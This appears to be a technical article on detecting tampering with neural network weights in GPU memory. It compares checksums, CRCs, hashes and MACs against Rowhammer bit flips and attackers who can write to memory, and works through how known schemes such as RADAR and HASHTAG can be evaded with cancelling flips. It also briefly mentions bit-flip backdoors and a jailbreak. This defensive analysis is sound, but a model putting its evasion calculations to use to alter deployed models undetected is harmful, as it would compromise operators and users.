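# Hashes, message authentication codes and checksums for verifying neural network weights during inference

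## How are weights altered in memory, and what can a check value do about it?

A trained neural network consists mostly of stored numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine what it computes. A large language model has billions of them. To run the model (inference), an operator copies the weights from a file into the memory of an accelerator, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU). The weights stay there for days or weeks, and the accelerator reads them again for each request.

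Operators often verify the weight file before they load it, by comparing a short fingerprint of its contents with one from the publisher. The copy in memory can still change afterwards if a memory chip develops a fault or an attacker alters it, and the GPU will go on computing with the altered weights. To detect this, a defender can compute a short value over the correct weights, store it, and compute it again over the weights in memory while the model runs. If the two values differ, something has changed. Checksums, cryptographic hashes and message authentication codes can all be used for this, but they differ greatly in overhead and in which faults or attacks they can detect.

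### What one flipped bit does to a weight

GPU memory is DRAM, in which each cell stores one bit as an electric charge. The charge leaks away, so the memory controller refreshes every row of cells dozens of times a second. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) gives the size of a row as 1 to 2 kilobytes, enough for 512 to 1,024 16-bit weights. An adjacent row may hold another part of the same model or, on a GPU shared by several customers, another customer's data.

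A bit flip changes one stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Its effect depends on the number format and on which bit it hits. In the compact int8 format, each weight is stored as a whole number from −128 to 127, which the software multiplies by a shared scale factor to get the actual weight. The lower seven bits count for 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 64, and the top bit, called the sign bit, counts for −128. The number 5 is stored as 00000101. Flipping its lowest bit gives 4, which hardly matters, but flipping its sign bit gives 10000101, or 5 − 128 = −123. A sign-bit flip always moves the value by 128 steps, half the range. With a scale factor of 0.01, this flip changes the weight from 0.05 to −1.23.

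That is also the worst a single flip can do to one int8 weight, since every pattern of eight bits lies within the range. The scale factor, however, is usually a floating-point number, and a flip in it alters every weight that shares it. A check that leaves out the scale factors would miss such a flip.

Floating-point weights have no such tight ceiling. The 16-bit format FP16 has one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits *e* and ten fraction bits *f*, and an ordinary number in it has the value

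(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *f*/1024).

A weight of 0.03125, or 2^−5, has an exponent field of 10, which is 01010 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the field to 11010, or 26, and the weight to 2^11 = 2,048, which is 65,536 times larger. Trained weights are nearly always smaller than 2 in magnitude, so their top exponent bit is nearly always 0, and flipping it nearly always makes them much larger. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of the same weight changes it only to about 0.03128. In bfloat16, another 16-bit format common in large language models, the exponent has eight bits, and flipping the top one changes 0.03125 to roughly 10^37.

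Lin and colleagues saw the same split between harmless and ruinous bits on real hardware. They ran five image classifiers with FP16 weights on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, and induced bit flips in its memory. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit, and they reduced the accuracy of the classifier ResNet50 from 80.26% to 0.08% and 0.02% respectively. Two more hit fraction bits, and no model lost as much as a tenth of a percentage point. These figures are the worst of 50 tries per model, each on a different weight, but the relative loss of accuracy, averaged over the five models, passed 99% after only eight tries. The attack did little to 32-bit weights, because none of the flips they had found lined up with the top exponent bit in that format.

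The case for checking is stronger when an altered model still seems to work, because users will notice a classifier with 0.02% accuracy without a check value. Lin and colleagues cite earlier research in which bit flips planted backdoors, which are hidden responses that only a chosen trigger sets off. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack that used bit flips to jailbreak a large language model, meaning to get past its refusals. An operator who watches only the average quality of the answers could miss either attack.

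### Accidental errors and Rowhammer

Some bit flips are accidental. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a field study of NVIDIA's A100 and H100 server GPUs, records more than 38,000 memory errors on Ampere-generation cards that the hardware could neither correct nor confine to the program they hit. Over 90% of them came from a few GPUs, and most occurred during testing, before normal service. Accidental corruption therefore looks like a problem of individual bad cards, which stress tests can weed out. However, the count excludes any errors that the hardware failed to detect.

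Attackers can alter weights deliberately with Rowhammer. Reading one row of memory very rapidly disturbs the charge in neighbouring rows, and some of their bits flip. The attacker only needs to be able to run an ordinary program on the same GPU, and doesn't need permission to write to the victim's data. Researchers have known about the effect in computers' main memory for over a decade. *GPUHammer* demonstrated it on separate graphics cards in 2025, but reported only eight flips in the four memory banks tested.

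A few bit flips were also enough to take control of a whole machine. A GPU keeps its page tables, the records of which program may use which part of memory, in the same DRAM as everything else. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues corrupted an entry in these tables, which let an unprivileged program read and write any part of the GPU's memory. They used this access to read secret keys belonging to a cryptographic library, copy the weights of a language model, and alter code that other programs were running. They then obtained a root shell on the host computer, which gave them full control of its operating system. The attack also worked on a machine with a single user, so renting a whole GPU to one customer does not prevent it if that customer runs untrusted code.

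### What error-correcting memory catches

Both attacks assumed that error-correcting code (ECC) was off. ECC is a set of extra memory bits that the controller computes from the data when it writes them and checks against the data at every read. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) inferred from the pattern of errors on an A6000 that the card keeps one byte of ECC for every 16 bytes of data, or eight 16-bit weights. If one bit in such a block flips, the controller repairs it. Two flipped bits raise an error that terminates every program running on the card. Three flipped bits give the same check result as a single flip of a different bit, so the controller flips that fourth bit, logs a successful repair and passes on data with four wrong bits.

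On GDDR6, the type of graphics memory in these cards, Lin and colleagues found that ECC slowed machine-learning programs by 3 to 10%. The extra bits also take up about 6.5% of the memory. Some operators leave ECC off to avoid this overhead. The *GPUBreach* team found two cloud companies that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. In July 2025, NVIDIA advised that system-level ECC "mitigates the Rowhammer problem" (quoted in The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000*, 2026), which was correct for the attacks of that time.

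*GPUThor*, from the same University of Toronto group, produced at least 500 times as many bit flips as any earlier attack on GPUs. The table gives Lin and colleagues' results from four banks on each card, with ECC off. "Double" and "triple" count the 16-byte blocks with two and three flipped bits, respectively.

| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Double flips | Triple flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 13 | 0 |
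| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 15 | 0 |
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 306 | 2 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 53 | 0 |

*GPUHammer* had found 16 flips per gigabyte on the A6000. The new figure for that card works out to about one bit in 70,000 flipping under attack. If those bits were spread evenly over the positions within a 16-bit weight, some 7,000 per gigabyte would be top exponent bits, though only those that flip from 0 to 1 make a weight very large. An attacker with eight flips has little choice of which bits to change, but one with thousands can select among them and look for useful combinations. Combinations matter for any check that two well-chosen errors can fool.

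The team tested ECC only on the A6000, because the provider of the other three cards did not let customers switch it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the takeover works on all four cards with ECC on, which goes beyond the experiments. Over four banks, the team counted 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, about one per hour of attack, and one silent corruption. The Hacker News's figure of one detected error every two hours comes from a single bank. The team used the silent corruption to gain root on the host even though the IOMMU, the hardware unit that limits which parts of the host's memory a device can reach, was on. They also exploited detected errors, because a program can keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the card stops, but that attack needed the IOMMU to be off.

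So ECC turns most attacks into crashes, which are at least visible. Errors that get past it are rare, with one case on one card, but that case raised no alarm. If the same bits had been part of a model's weights, the GPU would have kept computing with four wrong bits in a block of eight weights. NVIDIA changed its advice in August 2026. According to a summary of the new notice by OSG (2026), a research-computing consortium, operators should combine ECC with IOMMU isolation and should not treat ECC as a complete mitigation. They should also watch for a sudden rise in the number of corrected errors. This takes little effort and is worth doing, although Lin and colleagues found that the counter largely stops after a few thousand errors.

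### Server GPUs and newer memory

All these flips occurred on NVIDIA Ampere cards with GDDR6 memory, but the *GPUThor* patterns produced none on the A10, which is also an Ampere card with GDDR6. The largest models mostly run on server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks its chips in layers. The public record contains no successful attack on these GPUs. The Toronto group got no flips on an A100 in 2025. In 2026 it got none on an A30, which also has HBM, or on the newer Ada-generation cards it tried.

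This is weaker evidence of safety than it may look. The 2026 tests by Lin and colleagues examined one gigabyte per card and included no card with HBM3 or GDDR7, the memory used in the H100 and later GPUs. The cells in HBM2 can flip, since Olgun and Osseiran (2023), in *Read Disturbance in High Bandwidth Memory*, induced flips in six real chips, though their test boards gave them much closer control of the memory than a GPU program has. Some mixture of sturdier chips, better built-in defences and error correction inside the memory chip may protect the server cards. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell cards switch on this correction automatically where they support it, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*. Correction inside the chip can also hide single flips from researchers looking for them. The A100 relies on the same class of error-correcting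 code as the A6000, so three flips in one block would get past it in the same way if anyone managed to produce them there.

### Four threats

The strength of defence needed depends on how much control an attacker has over memory. The mildest case is a random fault, a bit flip that nobody chose. A flip-only attacker can flip some bits but cannot choose arbitrary contents. For example, someone who has only Rowhammer can flip bits only in cells that happen to be weak. A memory-writing attacker can read and write the accelerator's memory at will. A host-controlling attacker also controls the operating system or the serving software, which takes in requests and runs the model.

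Most published attacks on weights only flip bits, but an attacker who can flip bits may be able to do more. In *GPUBreach*, an unprivileged program started with a few flips, gained the ability to write anywhere in GPU memory and then took control of the host. A defence that holds only against flips assumes that the attacker will target the weights and not the page tables.

ECC protects well against random faults and hinders an attacker who can only flip bits. It gives no protection against an attacker who can write to memory, because the memory controller treats that attacker's changes like any other write and computes new ECC bits for the altered weights.

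### Check values

A check value is any short value that a defender computes from the weights to detect a change. In every scheme, the defender computes the check value while the weights are still correct and stores the result as the reference value. While the model is in service, the defender computes the check value again from the weights in memory and compares it with the reference value.

A toy layer has four int8 weights, 5, −3, 12 and 7, and its check value is their sum, so the reference value is 21. If the sign bit of the 5 flips, that weight becomes −123 and the sum becomes −107, which doesn't match the reference. The defender then knows that something in the layer is wrong, but not which weight, and can reload the layer from a good copy.

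A sum like this is a checksum, a check value made to catch accidental errors. Other checksums include the parity bit, which records whether the number of ones in the data is odd or even, and the cyclic redundancy check (CRC), which treats the data as a polynomial and keeps the remainder after dividing it by a fixed polynomial. Checksums take little computation and work well against accidental errors, but in the toy layer a second flip that adds 128 elsewhere would bring the sum back to 21, so the check would miss both flips.

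A cryptographic hash such as SHA-256 also turns data of any length into a short value (256 bits for SHA-256), but finding a second input with the same output is infeasible, even for someone who knows how the function works. The hash uses no secret, so anyone can compute it for altered weights, and an attacker who can overwrite the reference value can replace it with the new hash.

A message authentication code (MAC) closes that gap with a secret key. It computes a tag from the key and the weights, and nobody without the key can feasibly compute the right tag for altered weights. Verifying a tag also requires the key, so the machine that does the checking must keep it secret.

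The model's publisher creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. The publisher could sign the reference values once, and the machine that runs the model could confirm where they came from without holding a secret key.

### What the attacker knows

Whether a check value detects tampering depends on the attacker's control over memory and on what they know about the weights, the scheme (which function, over which layers, how often) and the key, if there is one. It is prudent to assume that every attacker knows the scheme, as cryptographers normally do, because serving software is often public and people disclose details.

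| Threat | The weights | The scheme | The key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random fault | Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Irrelevant |
| Flip-only attacker | Known if the model is public | Assume known | Not known |
| Memory-writing attacker | Can read them | Assume known | Can read it if it is in GPU memory |
| Host-controlling attacker | Can read them | Can read and change the checking program | Can read it unless separate hardware holds it |

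An attacker who knows the weights can work out in advance which bit flips do the most harm, or which ones leave a weak check value unchanged. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Keeping a model's weights secret hinders an attacker who can only flip bits, but not one who can write to memory. The entry for the key is based on a demonstrated attack, in which Lin and colleagues stole keys that were in GPU memory while a library used them. A MAC key stored there would be just as exposed, so it would be of little use against the attacker it was meant to stop.

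Which of the three steps fails depends on the attacker. An attacker who can only flip bits has to defeat the computation, either by finding a change that leaves the check value the same or by exploiting a change before the next comparison. An attacker who can write to memory can replace the stored reference value if it is within reach. An attacker who controls the host may not need to forge anything, because they can make the serving software skip the comparison and report that the weights passed. A longer hash does not prevent this. The defender has to move the comparison to a machine or chip outside the attacker's control and make sure that it reads the same weights that the model is using.

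A check value can only detect changes to the data it was computed from. In one *GPUBreach* experiment, Lin and colleagues changed a single branch instruction in the GPU code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's matrix arithmetic library, and model accuracy fell from as much as 80% to zero. The weights were unchanged, so any check value over them, keyed or not, would still have matched.

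## Can an attacker who knows a checksum get past it?

An attacker who knows how a checksum works can search for changes to the weights that leave its result the same, and such changes are easy to calculate for common checksums. If the attacker can only flip bits, making the changes is harder than calculating them, because the memory must allow exactly those flips.

### Parity and sums

A single parity bit changes with any one flip, and a second flip anywhere changes it back. The XOR checksum is stronger because it keeps a separate parity bit for each bit position. For int8 weights, for example, one parity bit covers all the lowest bits and another covers all the sign bits. Two flips then go undetected only if they hit the same position in two different weights. A sum misses two flips at the same bit position if one changes a 0 to a 1 and the other changes a 1 to a 0, because they cancel.

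In the toy layer from before, this happens if an attacker flips the sign bits of the 5 and the −3.

| | Before | Bits before | After | Bits after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 | 5 | 00000101 | −123 | 10000101 |
| Weight 2 | −3 | 11111101 | 125 | 01111101 |
| Weight 3 | 12 | 00001100 | 12 | 00001100 |
| Weight 4 | 7 | 00000111 | 7 | 00000111 |
| Sum | 21 | | 21 | |
| XOR checksum | | 11110011 | | 11110011 |

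There are 14 ones both times, so a single parity bit also matches, and none of the three checks detects the change.

A *k*-bit sum misses about (*k* + 1)/(2*k*²) of random double flips, or 7% for an 8-bit sum and 1.6% for a 32-bit one, but an attacker who can choose the pair succeeds every time. Two random flips hit the same bit position with probability 1/*k*, and there they cancel half the time, when they go in opposite directions. In the top position they cancel whatever their directions, because the sum drops the carry out of its top bit, so that bit gets no more protection than parity would give it. *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015), a study for the US aviation regulator, confirmed this approximation by simulation.

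A sum also ignores order, so an attacker who can write to memory could shuffle all the weights in a layer without changing the sum. The Fletcher checksum accounts for order by keeping a second sum and adding the first sum's current value to it after each chunk of data. The last chunk therefore counts once in the second sum, the one before it twice, and so on. Two opposite flips no longer cancel in the second sum, unless they are certain long distances apart, but three flips can cancel in both. For example, if the attacker adds 1 to the third-to-last chunk, subtracts 2 from the next and adds 1 to the last, the first sum changes by 1 − 2 + 1 = 0 and the second by 3 − 4 + 1 = 0.

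### Why a CRC depends only on which bits flip

The data bits are the coefficients of a polynomial *D*(*x*). A *k*-bit CRC is the remainder *R*(*D*) after dividing *D* × *x*^*k* by a fixed polynomial *G* of degree *k*. All arithmetic is modulo 2, so addition is the same as XOR.

Let *E* be a polynomial with a 1 at every flipped bit and a 0 everywhere else. The altered data are then *D* + *E*. Because the remainder of a sum is the sum of the remainders,

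*R*(*D* + *E*) = *R*(*D*) + *R*(*E*).

The check value stays the same exactly when *R*(*E*) = 0, which happens when *G* divides *E*. This condition does not depend on the weights *D*, so an attacker can calculate an undetectable set of flips without knowing them, and the same set works on any model. It also works anywhere in the block, because shifting the flips only multiplies *E* by a power of *x*.

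For example, a small CRC might use the generator polynomial *G* = *x*³ + *x* + 1, which is 1011 in binary. Flipping three bits in the pattern 1011 leaves this CRC unchanged. So does flipping any two bits seven positions apart, because *G* divides *x*^7 + 1.

Many CRCs start the division from a nonzero value, but keeping that value secret doesn't stop the attacker. For data of a given length, the starting value only adds a constant *C* to the result. The correct weights give *R*(*D*) + *C* and the altered ones give *R*(*D*) + *R*(*E*) + *C*, which are equal exactly when *R*(*E*) = 0, as before. Koopman and colleagues also note that the starting value has no effect on which flips a CRC detects. A secret constant added at the end cancels in the same way. Keeping *G* secret would prevent the attacker from knowing which patterns it divides, but standard CRCs use published polynomials.

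### How many flips CRC-32 is sure to detect

The smallest number of bit flips that a checksum can miss is called its Hamming distance. For a CRC, this distance depends on the polynomial and shrinks as the protected block grows. Koopman and colleagues give exact block-length limits for CRC-32, the version used in Ethernet. The table converts these limits to numbers of 16-bit weights.

| Block length, up to | 16-bit weights | Flips always detected | Fewest that can escape |
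|---|---|---|---|
| 268 bits | 16 | 5 | 6 |
| 2,974 bits | 185 | 4 | 5 |
| 91,607 bits | 5,725 | 3 | 4 |
| about 4.29 billion bits | 268 million | 2 | 3 |
| any longer block | | 1 | 2 |

A 16,384 by 16,384 matrix of 16-bit weights has 2^32 bits. CRC-32's remainders repeat every 2^32 − 1 positions, so flipping the first and last bits of this matrix leaves its check value unchanged.

An 8,192 by 8,192 matrix of 16-bit weights contains 2^30 bits, few enough that CRC-32 detects any two flips, but three flips can go undetected. For any two flipped bits, exactly one position in each cycle of 2^32 − 1 positions cancels their effect on the check value, and the matrix covers about a quarter of the cycle. An attacker who can flip any bit could therefore pick a damaging flip and soon find two harmless ones that restore the check value.

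A better choice of polynomial and block size makes a checksum considerably harder to get past. The polynomial that Koopman and colleagues list as 0x8F6E37A0 detects any three bit flips in blocks of up to about 2.15 billion bits. Another, 0xBA0DC66B, detects any five in blocks of up to 16,360 bits, or 1,022 16-bit weights. Storing 4 bytes for each such block adds only about 0.2% to the size of the model. For sparse accidental errors, this guarantee is better than that of a 32-bit hash, which has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of missing any given change, including a single flip. The difference is too small to matter much in practice, but it shows that cryptographic strength and error detection are separate properties.

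### RADAR and the bits it does not cover

In *RADAR*, Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021) present the best-known low-overhead scheme made for neural networks. They observed that the strongest bit-flip attack of the time, which uses gradients to choose the most damaging bits, chose sign bits for all 1,000 of its flips in ResNet-20 and 913 of 1,000 in ResNet-18, both int8 image classifiers. RADAR therefore adds up small groups of weights and keeps only two bits of each sum, those worth 128 and 256. The 128 bit changes with any odd number of sign-bit flips, and the 256 bit changes with two in the same direction. Two flips in opposite directions would cancel, so RADAR uses a secret 16-bit key for each layer to decide which weights to add and which to subtract (masking). It also forms each group from weights spaced some distance apart (interleaving), and that distance can be secret too. If a group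 fails the check, the software sets all its weights to zero. On ResNet-18, with groups of 512 weights, ten flips reduced accuracy from 69.79% to 0.18%, and RADAR restored it to about 61%. It detected about 9.6 of the ten flips on average. The check values took 5.6 kilobytes, and in a processor simulation the checks added 1.8% to the running time, compared with nearly 10% for a CRC.

Of the two secrets, interleaving provides most of the protection. Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who knows the scheme and adds ten opposite flips to the ten damaging ones. Detection dropped sharply without interleaving but barely changed with it. Masking alone is weak because two sign-bit flips in one group change the masked sum by either 0 or 256, depending on the key, so an attacker who knows the groups but not the key escapes detection about half the time. The key is also so short that an attacker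 who knew the groups and could read a dozen of the stored check values could quickly try all 65,536 keys. In the experiments, the interleaving spacing was the group size plus a fixed offset, which an attacker could guess, so a real deployment would need to choose the spacing at random.

The stored values need protection too. Velčický, Breier and colleagues (2024), in *DeepNcode*, object that an attacker can defeat RADAR by flipping one extra bit in the two-bit value. Li and colleagues had assumed that the values sit in memory on the processor chip, where Rowhammer cannot flip them. That is realistic for 5.6 kilobytes of values, but it makes the scheme depend on having such memory.

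An attacker can also avoid flipping the sign bits. Tol, Islam and colleagues planted a backdoor with real Rowhammer flips in a computer's main memory in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021). Their search adjusts the trigger image and the choice of weights together, and allows only one flip in each 4-kilobyte page of memory. With ten flips, ResNet-20 assigned 92.67% of images with the trigger to the attacker's chosen class, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.78% to 89.04%. Tol and colleagues argue that the same search could bypass RADAR by excluding the top bits, but they didn't run that version.

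The argument is plausible, but an attacker who avoids the top bits needs more flips to do the same damage. Li and colleagues found that an attacker limited to the bit below the sign bit needed around 30 flips to do the damage of ten sign-bit flips, and that storing a third bit of each sum detected those 30. Storing only two bits can still detect some of them. About half the time, a flip worth 64 carries into the bits that RADAR keeps, and an attacker who doesn't know the mask cannot tell when. Thirty such flips in separate groups would almost certainly set off at least one alarm. Flips worth 1 or 2 would rarely do so, but each also changes the model very little.

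Tol and colleagues estimate that covering all eight bits would add 40.11% to the running time of ResNet-20, which looks too high. The figure is eight times RADAR's share of the running time in the original simulation (3.5 of 69.8 milliseconds), as though each bit needed a separate pass. RADAR already adds up complete 8-bit weights and discards most of the sum, so keeping the low bits should need more storage but hardly any more time. For ResNet-20, with groups of eight weights, storing nine bits per group instead of two would increase the storage from 8.2 to about 37 kilobytes, for a model of about 275 kilobytes. Even this fuller sum would miss opposite flips in the same bit position.

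### Are flips too few and too badly placed to matter?

Collision resistance means that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same check value. None of the checksums above has it. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, consider it "unnecessary" against bit flips, because flips alter only a few bits. They were protecting the key-value cache, the intermediate results that a language-model server stores for reuse, but the same reasoning would apply to weights. They used SHA-256 anyway, since the serving software already included it, and suggested xxHash3, a fast hash with no cryptographic claims, as a possible replacement. They are clearly right for their threat model, a single flipped bit, which even one parity bit would detect.

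Early measurements also support checksums when there is more than one flip. *GPUHammer* reported eight flips, all in different rows and no two close together. Tol and colleagues studied computer memory with far more vulnerable cells, about 34 in each 4-kilobyte page. They calculated the odds that a 128-megabyte buffer, which has 32,768 pages, would contain a page that flips at the exact positions they wanted. A match was practically certain for one position, but the chance fell to about 3% for two positions in the same page and 0.003% for three.

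A sum is less safe than these odds suggest, because the attacker can use any opposite pair in the same group rather than two particular positions. Interleaving can also help an attacker who has discovered the spacing. A group of 512 neighbouring int8 weights usually fits within one page, but with a spacing of about 512 the group extends over about 64 pages. The attacker can then look for one suitable flip in each of two pages, which is easier than finding both in the same page.

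The flip densities measured since then allow a rough estimate. Suppose that a gigabyte of int8 weights is divided into groups of 512, that vulnerable bits are spread evenly, and that each can flip in only one direction, so half of them hold the value they can flip from. One in eight vulnerable bits would then be a sign bit, and half of those would be usable. At the density that Lin and colleagues measured on the A6000 in *GPUThor*, that leaves 7,155 usable sign bits per gigabyte, which form about 25.6 million pairs. With roughly 2.1 million groups, about 12 of these pairs should have both bits in the same group, and in half of those 12 the flips go in opposite directions. An unmasked sum would therefore miss about six pairs per gigabyte.

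| Measurement | Vulnerable bits per gigabyte | Usable sign bits | Undetected pairs per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer*, A6000 | 16 | 1 | 0.0000001 |
| *GPUThor*, A6000 | 114,488 | 7,155 | 6 |
| *GPUThor*, A5000 | 377,552 | 23,597 | 66 |

The number of pairs grows with the square of the density of flips, so a 7,000-fold increase in flips produced about 50 million times as many pairs. The assumption that flips are spread evenly is fairly accurate. It predicts 49 double flips within 16-byte blocks on the tested part of the A6000 and 264 on the A5000, where Lin and colleagues counted 53 and 306. Real flips cluster slightly more than assumed, which helps the attacker.

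Six pairs per gigabyte do not yet make a working attack. Most of them would hit weights that hardly matter; Li and colleagues cite an earlier result in which 100 random flips lowered a model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. The attacker must also find the vulnerable bits first, and to do this Lin and colleagues hammered each 128-megabyte bank of the A6000 for a full day. Sums over small groups of weights therefore still offer real protection, but one sum for a whole layer does not. At the A6000's density, a layer of 8,192 by 8,192 int8 weights would have about 450 usable sign-bit flips, which form about 50,000 opposite pairs from which the attacker can choose the most harmful.

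A CRC over a whole layer is harder to evade, but an attacker can still do it. With 16-bit weights, a matrix of this size would contain about 7,200 usable flips across all bit positions. A random set of flips has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of escaping CRC-32, so about 14 sets of three and 25,000 sets of four should go undetected. Nearly a quarter of those sets of four would include a top exponent bit. An ordinary computer can find the sets of four by calculating the remainder for each of the 26 million pairs of flips and looking for matches. Dividing the layer into blocks of about 1,000 weights and using the five-flip polynomial would remove nearly all the undetected sets, because at this density a block rarely contains two or more usable flips.

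The argument that a checksum doesn't need collision resistance fails completely if the attacker can write to memory, as in *GPUBreach*. The attacker can change a layer in any way, then flip bits in other weights so that the CRC matches its original value. For a 32-bit CRC, choosing those bits means solving 32 linear equations, where the unknowns are whether to flip the lowest fraction bit in each of about 40 weights. The equations nearly always have a solution, typically with about 20 flips, and each flip changes an FP16 weight by less than 0.1%. Matching a plain sum is even easier. Checking the weights in short blocks doesn't prevent this, since the attacker can do the same for each altered block.

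## What do short hashes of selected layers detect, and what do they miss?

A defender can save computation by checking only the layers that an attacker is most likely to alter. *HASHTAG* (Javaheripi and Koushanfar, 2021) proposed this for image classifiers on small embedded computers. The software stores a one-byte hash for each of a few layers, recomputes the hashes whenever the classifier receives an image, and raises an alarm if any has changed. The operator then reloads the weights from a good copy. With one to five layers checked, the scheme detected every attack in the paper's tests, but none of those attacks tried to avoid the check.

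### The Pearson hash

HASHTAG uses a hash function that Pearson (1990), in *Fast Hashing of Variable-Length Text Strings*, designed for looking up words quickly. It needs a table *T* that lists the numbers from 0 to 255 in scrambled order, each exactly once. The hash starts at *h*₀ = 0 and takes in one byte *x*ₙ at a time:

*h*ₙ = *T*(*h*ₙ₋₁ XOR *x*ₙ).

The value after the last byte is the hash. Pearson notes that with an unscrambled table, where *T*(*i*) = *i*, the hash would be the XOR checksum. Scrambling the table makes the hash also depend on the order of the bytes.

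The toy layer's weights 5, −3, 12 and 7 are stored as the bytes 5, 253, 12 and 7. With the table Pearson printed, the first step gives 0 XOR 5 = 5 and *T*(5) = 178. The second gives 178 XOR 253 = 79 and *T*(79) = 248. The table below shows the running value after each weight for the correct layer and three altered versions.

| After weight | Correct layer | 5 → −123 | 5 → −123 and −3 → 125 | 5 → −123 and −3 → 108 |
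|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 2 | 248 | 117 | 0 | 248 |
| 3 | 254 | 11 | 249 | 254 |
| 4 (the hash) | 139 | 249 | 184 | 139 |

The Pearson hash detects the two sign-bit flips in the fourth column, which parity, the sum and the XOR checksum missed. It misses the changes in the last column because 108 brings the running value back to 248.

### One changed byte and several

A change to a single byte always changes the hash. Suppose that only byte *m* differs. The running value before it is the same in both versions, so the XOR with *x*ₘ gives two different numbers, and *T* maps different numbers to different results. The remaining bytes are identical, so the same two operations keep the running values different through the last step. *The universality of iterated hashing over variable-length strings* (Lemire, 2010) proves the same for any chain whose steps are reversible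 in this way. The guarantee covers any number of bit flips within one int8 weight, but it doesn't cover flips in both bytes of a 16-bit weight.

Two changes can cancel. If the attacker alters byte *m* and later byte *n*, the running values just before *n* are *h*ₙ₋₁ in the correct layer and some other value *h*′ₙ₋₁ in the altered one. The hashes match only if the new byte *x*′ₙ satisfies

*x*′ₙ = *x*ₙ XOR *h*ₙ₋₁ XOR *h*′ₙ₋₁.

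When an attack changes several bytes in a layer, exactly one of the 256 possible values of the last changed byte restores the original one-byte hash, so Javaheripi and Koushanfar put the chance of a miss at 1/256, or about 0.4%. (For two changes it is strictly 1/255, because the second byte's original value can never restore the hash.) They confirmed the figure by changing between 2 and 16 bytes at random in 1,000-byte inputs. If an attack makes several changes in each of two checked layers, both hashes have to match by accident, and the chance of a miss falls to 1 in 65,536. The paper labels its formula for this chance a lower bound on detection, but the formula gives the chance of a miss.

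These odds hold for an attacker who cannot predict the hash. Anyone who knows the table and the order of the bytes can use the equation to calculate a second change that cancels the first, as in the last column of the toy example. That change took three bit flips, but the attacker can search further along the layer for a byte that needs fewer. The required pattern is different at each later byte and looks random, so a single flip is enough for about one byte in 32.

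This also makes the attack practical with Rowhammer. A layer of 8,192 by 8,192 int8 weights would contain about 3,600 usable flips, under the same assumptions as before and at the flip density that Lin and colleagues measured on the A6000 in *GPUThor*. These flips form 6.4 million pairs. About 25,000 of the pairs (one in 255) leave the hash unchanged, and nearly 6,000 of those include a sign bit. An attacker could find them all in a few minutes on one processor core.

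### Choosing which layers to check

HASHTAG chooses layers by estimating how much the classifier's loss, its measure of error, would change if a weight *p* changed sign. Trying this on every weight would take too long, so the estimate uses the gradient ∂*L*/∂*p*, which is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Going from *p* to −*p* is a move of 2*p*, so the loss changes by about 2*p* × ∂*L*/∂*p*. Squaring this and dropping the constant gives the sensitivity score

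*S*(*p*) = (*p* × ∂*L*/∂*p*)².

One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradients of all weights. A layer's score is the average sensitivity of its five most sensitive weights, because the attack in the experiments averaged no more than about five flips in any one layer. The defender also needs data to compute the loss, and Javaheripi and Koushanfar set aside 20 training images per class for this.

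However, a sign-bit flip moves an int8 weight by a fixed 128 steps instead of turning *p* into −*p*. In the same layer, a weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.02 scores 0.0001, and a weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 0.1 scores 0.000001, so the first appears 100 times as sensitive. But a sign-bit flip moves both by the same distance, and by the same kind of estimate it would change the loss five times as much for the second weight. The score is therefore too low for small weights with steep gradients. It was still useful for choosing layers in practice. On ResNet-20, the two layers with the highest scores also received the most flips.

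### What the tests found

Javaheripi and Koushanfar tested six image classifiers with int8 weights. They attacked each classifier with the leading gradient-based attack of the time, using 50 different random seeds. Each run flipped bits until the classifier did no better than guessing, and counted as detected if the hash of at least one checked layer changed. They timed the hashing on a Jetson TX2, an embedded board with an ARM processor and a small NVIDIA GPU. The last two columns divide the hashing time by the time the classifier took on the ARM processor and on the GPU.

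| Classifier | Layers | Average flips per attack | Checked layers needed | Hashing time | Share of CPU inference | Share of GPU inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | 11 | 90 | 1 | 0.1 ms | 0.007% | 0.09% |
| AlexNet | 8 | 25 | 1 | 1.3 ms | 0.016% | 0.54% |
| ResNet-20 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0.1 ms | 0.015% | 0.17% |
| ResNet-34 | 37 | 9 | 3 | 1.8 ms | 0.004% | 0.78% |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 8 | 2 | 0.7 ms | 0.003% | 0.35% |
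| MobileNetV2 | 53 | 3 | 5 | 0.1 ms | 0.004% | 0.05% |

"Checked layers needed" is the fewest layers that had to be checked to detect all 50 attacks. Each checked layer takes 257 bytes of storage, 256 for its own table and one for the hash, so even MobileNetV2 needed only 1.3 kilobytes.

The number of layers the defender must check rises almost steadily as the number of flips falls. An attack that scatters 90 flips over 11 layers is very likely to hit whichever layer the defender checks. MobileNetV2 failed after three flips on average, and checking three layers detected only 96.2% of those attacks. The detection rate therefore depends in large part on the attacker needing several flips, and a partial check would be much less likely to detect an attack that needs only one.

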